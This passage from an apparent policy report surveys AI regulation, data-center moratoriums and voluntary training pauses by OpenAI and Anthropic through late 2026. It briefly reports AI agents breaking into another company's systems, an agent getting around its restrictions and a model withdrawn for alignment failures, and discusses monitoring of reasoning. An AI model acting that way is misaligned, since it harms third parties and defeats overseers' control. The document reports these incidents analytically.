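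New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest provision before it became law. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 (2026) takes a similar approach but adds outside audits.

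Governments have also delayed laws on how businesses use AI. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it, and The National Law Review now gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for the state's rules on such decisions. The delay has little bearing on frontier training, which the law never covered.

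### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, gives regulators stronger powers than any American law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

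These powers affect training only indirectly, because a company can train a model in Texas and not sell it in Europe. OpenAI built its video generator Sora but left Europe out of the initial release in December 2024, and Altman mentioned the need to comply with regulation.

The EU has delayed a different part of the act. "High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, were to face strict duties from August 2026 or August 2027, depending on the type. Companies and governments complained that the technical standards were not ready, and a package of amendments known as the Omnibus moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus is decent evidence that Europe has become more cautious about burdening businesses. But the powers over general-purpose models started on time, so the Omnibus does not prove that Europe is giving up on regulating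 AI, as people sometimes claim it does.

China has required approval before release for longer than any other government. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The government softened the April draft of these rules before issuing the final version in July, which exempted research and development that companies do not offer to the public. The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The assessments deal largely with content, including political content, so the rules have lasted more than three years without stopping companies from training more capable models.

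### Limits on data centers

American local governments have restricted data centers much faster than states have restricted models. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had adopted a moratorium or ban by early October 2026, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Chang (2026) reported just over 300 at the end of June in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, the vast majority of them adopted in 2026.

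Other trackers found far fewer. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that the National League of Cities had counted 76 local governments in August that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or ban. That count is probably too low, because Mooresville joined 56 other municipalities in North Carolina alone when it approved a moratorium in November, according to WFAE's *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects* (2026).

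On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count for the whole year up to 4 November, in which voters favored limits in 46 of 47 measures. Some of those 46 results created no new restriction, because voters were rejecting a proposal that would have helped developers.

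Counts of moratoriums adopted also overstate how many are in force, because most last only 6 to 12 months, according to the dataset *Moratorium Nation*. Denton, Texas, recently adopted one that lasts only 90 days, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. Many moratoriums from early 2026 will expire by mid-2027 unless councils extend them. Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its moratorium to the end of June 2027.

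Councils choose temporary limits on data centers partly for legal reasons. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) warns that a permanent ban would almost certainly fail in court, because a town generally cannot exclude a lawful use of land altogether. A ban in Monterey Park, California, may test this. In June, 88 percent of the city's voters approved it, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) calls it the first permanent ban passed by American voters. Many of the November measures are narrower, and either cap a facility's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or apply for a limited period, such as 180 days.

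In the states, governors have mattered more than legislatures. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centers, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 and legislators failed to override the veto. She then signed a law denying data centers some state tax incentives. New York's Governor Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium by executive order in July, while still negotiating over a law, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). Her successor could revoke such an order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. By August, legislators in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*. A Vermont bill would impose a moratorium until July 2030 (Volcovici, *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill*,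 2026).

So far these limits have delayed little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on a project-by-project check by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in moratorium areas. Only about 2.3 gigawatts of that (11 percent) was likely to be late, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027. Most moratoriums covered the wrong site, came after the developer had its permit, or would expire before the project needed one.

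SemiAnalysis finished its count before the November votes and left out a pause by the Texas environmental regulator, so the effect may now be larger. Limits on new projects also take years to affect the supply of computing. More than 1,500 data centers were in development in February 2026, compared with about 3,000 in operation, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026). State law often protects projects that have already been approved.

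The National Law Review notes that existing data centers face less competition when new ones are hard to build, so their owners may be able to charge more rent. These owners would have less reason to fight limits on construction than developers who are still looking for land, which may help the limits last.

Most voters who supported the measures were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, Landes cautions against treating their support as opposition to AI research. A developer that brings its own power supply and a quiet cooling system could satisfy many of these voters and still train any AI model it wanted there.

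### Congress after the 2026 election

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate. The Republican Congress declined to restrict AI, but Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The strictest proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would require developers to get permission from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced models, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The department would have access to developers' data centers, and the worst offenders could spend 20 years in prison.

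The bill would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until the department had a review process. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twice that by outside estimates, so the pause would cover essentially every frontier model. The department could then move the threshold as the technology changed. This could help keep better software from making the limit obsolete, but a hostile administration could also raise the threshold until it covered no systems.

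Other proposals are milder. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. Some Democrats want to end a tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of data center equipment immediately, which would make large training runs more expensive but not restrict them directly.

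Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said in May that the bill was widely viewed as unlikely to advance. The new majority improves the bill's chances in committee but does little to help it get past a veto.

None of these proposals is law. Those already introduced will expire if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced. If Trump vetoes a bill, it needs two-thirds of both houses to become law. The National Law Review suggests attaching AI provisions to spending or defence bills that he could not easily veto, and gives the best odds to children's online safety and controls on chip exports. Ritesh Malik, an entrepreneur, told NDTV that he expects no sweeping law before 2029.

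Others are more hopeful. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" because state laws were putting pressure on Congress. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University thought Democrats might do well to build on a framework the White House published in March 2026. Its aims included protecting children, restraining electricity costs and respecting intellectual property. A law with those aims might well pass, but it would not limit the training of frontier models.

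Outside Congress, a new group called Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier AI development. Its model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which persuaded the House to pass a non-binding resolution in 1983 but never achieved a freeze. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, says a halt would give Congress time to write good laws.

### How close any law comes to limiting training

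Europe has probably come closest to limiting AI development. Developers can sign a code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code could in principle stop a training run, but signing is voluntary and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

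Since October 2022 the United States has barred companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China. These export controls restrict the computing power that Chinese developers can buy for training, but they set no ceiling on the models themselves. The controls do seem to limit Chinese developers, since in 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

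The chip export controls have also survived a change of president, and they are the closest any government has come to a lasting constraint on AI development. If they still bind in October 2027, they will have lasted five years. Biden tightened them in 2023, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a better chip than the earlier rules had allowed. The controls are mainly meant to keep America ahead, so they don't slow the leading companies.

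The table lists the main measures by date. For bills that never took effect, the last column counts from the vote in the legislature.

| Measure | Adopted | What it allows officials to do | What happened next | Time until change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls on China | October 2022 | Block sales of advanced chips | Tightened in 2023, eased in 2025 | 1 year, then about 3 years |
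| China's generative AI rules | July 2023 | Stop a public release | Labelling duties added in 2025 | 2 years |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Require reports on training and tests | Revoked | 15 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Enforcement began on schedule in August 2026 | No delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2024 | Keep a product off the EU market | Delayed by 12–16 months | About 2 years |
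| California's SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | Ask a court to stop a dangerous release | Vetoed | 1 month |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Require disclosure and incident reports | None so far | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Require disclosure and incident reports | Ban on risky releases dropped before it took effect | 6 months |
| Trump's order against state AI laws | December 2025 | Sue states and consider withholding money | States kept legislating | – |
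| Illinois's SB 315 | 2026 | Require disclosure and audits | None so far | – |
| New York's data center moratorium | July 2026 | Pause new data centers | None so far | – |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Nothing binding | None so far | – |

### Backlash or accumulation

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt describes the early part of this history as a panic that provoked its own backlash. In Techdirt's *2024*, written at the end of that year, she argues that alarm surged in 2023 with two open letters about the dangers of AI and a flood of frightening news coverage. Campaigners then demanded more and more, with one proposal calling for a 20-year pause instead of the six months requested in the first letter. Once the alarm led to legislation, she writes, people who had listened to it regretted listening.

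Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the EU's AI Act, said its requirements were perhaps too strict. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, complained in a report that regulation was holding back young technology companies. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a bipartisan House task force advised Congress not to burden developers without clear evidence of risk.

Weiss-Blatt's best argument is that the proposed thresholds for banning models are too low. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the second letter, had proposed banning open-source models above 10²³ training operations. That would have covered Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and which few people would now call dangerous. The threshold of 10²⁵ in the Ban Superintelligence Act is open to the same objection, because it would cover models that people have used for years. A supporter could answer that the bill is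 meant to stop the next models and that a low threshold is the easiest way to be sure of including them.

The AI Now Institute has almost the opposite politics but also dates the change to 2024 and early 2025, citing the veto, the end of Biden's order and the EU's decision in February 2025 to withdraw a planned directive on AI liability. It blames companies, which called for regulation while it was hypothetical and opposed it once it was proposed. This resembles Coffee's account of banking, in which an organised industry regains its advantage as public anger fades. Moderate, well-supported rules should survive if Weiss-Blatt is right, but companies will fight even modest ones if AI Now is. Newsom's approval of SB 53 after his veto of SB 1047 fits Weiss-Blatt's explanation better, but the amendments to the RAISE Act suggest that New York's governor would not accept even a release ban limited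 to critical harm.

States kept legislating despite the backlash. The Senate rejected the block on state laws by 99 votes to 1 five months after Trump revoked Biden's order. California and New York passed their frontier laws later in 2025. By McGuireWoods' count, states also enacted more than 40 of over 200 bills on data centers that year. Legislators would have had little reason to do any of this if alarm had collapsed after 2023.

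The alarm about AI later returned. Weiss-Blatt expected society eventually to confront how the fear of extinction had become so influential. But by late 2026 several heads of AI companies were voicing that fear, and AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. The alarm of 2023 rested mostly on forecasts, which are easier to dismiss than incidents. She could reply that the new panic will also provoke a backlash, and the bills of 2027 will be a reasonable test of that.

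The two accounts are easier to reconcile given which provisions survived. California and New York dropped the power to stop a dangerous release but enacted duties to publish plans and report incidents. The number of American rules therefore grew during the backlash, but the surviving rules constrain developers very little. Europe, by contrast, kept the power to withdraw a model, and that power took effect on time. Coffee suggests that no single party can undo European reforms, which would explain the difference. However, the Commission has had the power for only four months and may be reluctant to use it against American companies.

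Disclosure laws could still lead to stricter ones. Incident reports give legislators evidence that they lacked in 2024, and an agency that receives them has a reason to ask for more authority. But politicians can cite a disclosure law as proof that they have already acted. Both effects are plausible, and the oldest of these state laws has been in force for less than a year.

President Trump ended both Biden's order and the diffusion rule, and replaced the order with one meant to remove barriers to AI development. Legislatures have mostly postponed or narrowed their own laws, often before the laws took effect. Counting only repeals would therefore miss most of the ways AI rules have weakened since 2023.

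## What AI companies have held back, and for how long

No law caps the models that developers may train, so companies have decided for themselves when to stop or wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases several times in 2026. Neither stopped all its work, and the training pauses that have ended lasted only weeks.

### The record so far

For most of the cases in the table, the main evidence is what the company itself has said.

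| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued | Lifted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the full GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Fear of misuse | 9 months, February to November 2019 | Research, release of smaller versions | Yes |
| Nothing, but a pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind (Anthropic) | Precaution | 29 months, September 2023 to February 2026 | Training and releases | Pledge dropped |
| Reinforcement learning for coming releases (OpenAI) | Agents broke into another company's systems | 2 weeks, August 2026 | Other research, existing products | Yes |
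| Training and evaluation of the most capable models (OpenAI) | An agent got around its restrictions | About 11 days, from September 2026 | Existing products, release of a cheaper model | Yes |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Alignment failures | Permanent for that version | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol | Newer version out by 19 November 2026 |
| Pretraining of the next model (Anthropic) | No incident, by its own account | At least 6 weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | Smaller-scale research, existing products | Not yet |
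| General release of new frontier models (Anthropic) | Weak detection of misuse | Open-ended, announced 30 November 2026 | Existing products | Not yet |
| Use of a new model in research on its successors (Anthropic) | Risk of recursive self-improvement | 14 days per model | Safety research, use of older models | Experimental |

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the model after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, calls GPT-2 "quaint" in hindsight and notes that Anthropic's leaders were among those who worried about it.

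### Promises to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such promises to the first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He thought critics should worry less about the promises' lack of rigour and more about whether companies kept revising them and resolved the open questions.

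In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause development from its policy. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Dario Amodei ran the company from the time it made the pledge until it removed it. Anthropic never announced a pause under the pledge, so it is hard to say whether the pledge ever constrained anything.

OpenAI's promises also depend on its rivals. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a system with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical". But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause protects a company from being the only one to wait, but it also lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's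 promises.

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The pause covered models OpenAI was preparing to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

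OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that this pause had a "real competitive cost". The pause seems to have lasted about 11 days, though their statement doesn't give its length.

OpenAI then withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of alignment failures, meaning that the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. Zvi reported in *AI #188*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, that OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it described as approaching Astra's quality. By 19 November, he reported in *AI #195*, customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra. The withdrawal was a real precaution, but it left OpenAI without a new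 flagship for only about seven weeks.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has also held back releases. In spring 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #162*, it kept a model called Mythos inside the company while it prepared for what it saw as a step change in hacking ability. The delay it announced on 30 November instead affected pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data.

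In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would not train its next generation of models until it had better alignment and security, and that it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic engineers have meanwhile moved from improving models' capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, harder to steal.

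Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier in November, so its customers already had a new model when the pause began.

Outsiders have no easy way to check how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Reassigning more than 100 people is better evidence of a sacrifice than changing the schedule, because those people can't easily do both jobs.

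Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic has not promised to continue them for five years, even if they work.

### How much progress six weeks is worth

Two measures of AI progress give a sense of the size of the delay. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, while Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14. At 15 points a year, six weeks is worth

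15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points.

This is about a tenth of the distance between the best model of August 2025 and the best of September 2026.

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Several recent estimates have this length doubling about every four months. If it doubles every *d* days, a delay of *t* days reduces it by a factor of

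F = 2^(t/d)

With *t* at 42 days and *d* at about 122, F is about 1.27. A developer that would have had a model capable of 16-hour tasks would instead have one capable of about 12.6-hour tasks. With the shorter doubling time of 89 days that METR estimated in January 2026, F would be about 1.39. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could confirm a difference of this size for the newest models.

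The table applies both formulas to the delays that companies have adopted or proposed, using 15 points a year and a four-month doubling time.

| Full stop lasting | Index points | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| 6 weeks | 1.7 | 1.27 |
| 60 days | 2.5 | 1.41 |
| 90 days | 3.7 | 1.67 |

These figures assume that everything stops, and a partial pause would lose less progress. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will offset part of the delay. If it made up for a third of the lost progress, the net delay would be four weeks, equivalent to about 1.2 points or a factor of 1.17 in task length.

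A waiting period works differently from a single delay, because it applies to every new model. Suppose a company completes a new frontier model every six months, or 182 days, and each one has to wait *w* days before helping to build the next. If no useful work happened during the wait, progress would slow by

w / (182 + w)

A 14-day wait would slow the company by 7 percent, a 60-day wait by 25 percent, and a 90-day wait by 33 percent. These figures are much too high, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The actual slowdown would grow as AI did more of the research, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow development.

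### How fast models are improving

Epoch's index shows fast but fairly steady progress up to September 2026, while METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If METR is right, a six-week delay sets Anthropic back as much as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

The two findings are compatible. Epoch's index tracks the best model available from any company, while METR studied one company's internal data. Improvements inside a company take time to reach a product. METR also looked at tasks with clear goals, which are easier for AI to speed up than deciding what to research.

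Anthropic has been more cautious about what automation has achieved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It also said that recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. More code does not speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes up half of a project and becomes eight times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

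1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8

The half is only an assumption, but it shows how an eightfold increase in code could fit with METR's estimate of a doubling in speed.

Google kept up its pace, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A Google manager said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra had already matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, according to Zvi. When several companies are this close, a delay at one may not delay the world's best model. The 1.7 points measure only Anthropic's possible loss, and the industry's loss could be close to zero.

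### Amodei's five principles for law

Amodei doesn't think voluntary steps are enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger the public. His 30 November essay sets out five principles for a federal law that would apply only to frontier developers. Diario TI describes the principles in detail.

Companies would first have to report serious incidents and assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would also have to give outside "embedded evaluators" access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.

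Amodei's fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model could do safety work but could not help develop further frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to require.

Under the last principle, an agency would set capability thresholds and block any model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for the thresholds. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he also wrote that federal law would be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so most state rules could be stricter.

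Zvi supports much of this but doubts that risk assessments would have much force. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its main safety policy. California can enforce that framework, but probably not a promise that appears only in the main policy. He also reports that the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

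### OpenAI's shared limits

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed their own limits, including a ceiling on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, can exceed human abilities. The ceiling could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" on X, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

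OpenAI's proposal doesn't assign anyone to enforce the limits. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it relies on standards the companies would agree on among themselves, and that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that broke it. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, a public agency could refuse permission to train a model, though neither proposal would end AI development.

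OpenAI wants to base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its average error over N tokens is

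L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the loss, and the perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower values are better.

OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on text they have not seen in training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it considers transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. A model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions after an upgrade. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

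OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to commit to stopping at agreed limits until they can monitor AI better. One condition for going further might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Reuters noted that he did not specify the condition or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

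A fixed computing limit gradually becomes obsolete as better software lets developers train equally capable models with less computing power. A limit on perplexity would still apply, because perplexity measures how well the trained model predicts text.

But this measure misses a lot of progress. Zvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Much of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the measure does not capture. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 might therefore have allowed nearly all the advances of the next two and a half years. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test their models on different data.

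OpenAI's curve fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but says that any limit based on it would need other measures to cover its weaknesses. The two companies have at least begun to publish data that would help others judge whether either is slowing down.

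### Why companies hold back

Genuine caution explains some of this behaviour better than critics admit. OpenAI paused work on its best models and published data that could help its competitors. Anthropic delayed its next model even though Google was still releasing new ones. But only nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. According to Zvi, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but does not explain how the company would recognise this.

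A careful company can still have reasons not to stop alone. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the most careful company leads, and 60 percent if it drops out and others lead. Suppose a general halt would raise the chance to 95 percent, and *q* is the probability that the others would follow if the careful company stopped. Stopping is better only if

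0.95q + 0.60(1 − q) > 0.80

which requires *q* to be above about 57 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to stop by itself. The calculation is also convenient for any company that thinks of itself as the careful one.

The commercial explanation has several versions. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions the theory that Amodei's first essay, in September, was marketing for Anthropic's share offering. That theory fits the November delay poorly, since Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. Manton argues more convincingly that a general pause would suit a company that would keep earning billions of dollars in revenue. Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that companies with large legal teams would write the rules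 and shut out newcomers.

Amodei's proposals only partly answer this. They exempt smaller companies, but a newcomer would have to comply as soon as it reached the frontier. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, which a company trying only to protect its position would probably not request. Amodei acknowledges that caution can bring a competitive advantage. He tells new recruits who joined because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy it. Restraint that helps with recruiting or sales may last longer than restraint that only costs money, but companies will probably not take it further than it benefits them.

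Fear of lawsuits may matter as well. American courts often ask whether a company took reasonable care, and one classic test treats it as negligent if it skipped a precaution whose cost B was less than the expected harm it would have prevented:

B < ΔP × L

Here L is the size of the harm and ΔP is how much the precaution would have reduced its probability. In September, Amodei warned that misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A delay costing $2 billion would be worth it if it reduced the probability of a $200 billion harm by more than one percentage point. A chief executive who has published such a warning would find it hard to claim later that the damage was unforeseeable.

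Legal risk would explain pauses that follow an incident, as both of OpenAI's did. It explains Anthropic's delay less well, since by the company's account no incident caused it. Amodei also opposes letting companies avoid liability just by complying with AI law, although that protection would be valuable to a company worried about lawsuits.

### Rivalry with China

Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept going at the same pace, a six-week delay for all American companies would use up roughly 12 to 23 percent of that lead, and repeated delays could use up the rest. This is the most serious strategic objection to a slowdown in the United States alone. President Trump put it more bluntly, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected Amodei's September proposal.

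Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through tighter controls on chip exports, limits on Chinese companies' remote access to data centers, and better protection against theft and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if Chinese companies had to push the frontier forward themselves instead of following it. If much of their progress comes from copying American models, a pause in the United States would slow them too. It would have less effect on any company that could already do original research at the frontier.

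These measures make an agreement with China harder to reach. Xi Jinping called Amodei's September proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for similar reasons. According to Scientific American, Anthropic had suggested in June that a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI might loosely follow the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but gave few details. The main such treaty required both superpowers to destroy missiles and let each other inspect. China might accept mutual inspection more readily than a slowdown combined with restrictions on its chips.

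### Antitrust law

American law also makes it risky for companies to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output. Companies can be fined, and anyone their agreement harmed can sue for three times the damage. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

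Competitors who agree to limit what they do can break antitrust law even if their purpose is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. That agreement harmed the public, while delaying a dangerous AI model might protect it, but the case shows that courts can treat a joint slowdown in technology as illegal even if it does not fix prices.

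Companies still have considerable room to act. Each may pause on its own and publicly explain why, and others may follow as long as they have not agreed with each other to do so. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan roughly this way, with each developer adopting the limits individually. Competitors can also write technical safety standards together and lobby jointly for a law. A private agreement not to train past a certain level would be the hardest step to defend, since it comes closest to a limit on output.

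Zvi reads the White House accord as permission for the companies to meet and agree on safety standards. The accord may make a federal lawsuit less likely, but it can't change the Sherman Act. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to support prices by saying that federal officials knew and went along. A new administration could also take a different view. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four car makers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the first Trump administration wanted. It dropped the case a few months later.

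Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or require every company to wait. Under a mandatory waiting period like Amodei's, the companies would not need to agree on anything. OpenAI's shared limits would need either an exemption or a design that let each company show it had made its own decision.

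## What the public, researchers and forecasters expect

Whether Congress makes every AI company wait will depend partly on what voters want and how much they care. Most pollsters who have repeated their questions about AI since 2023 found more worry in their latest surveys than in 2025. But few Americans name AI when asked about the country's most important problem.

### Concern since 2023

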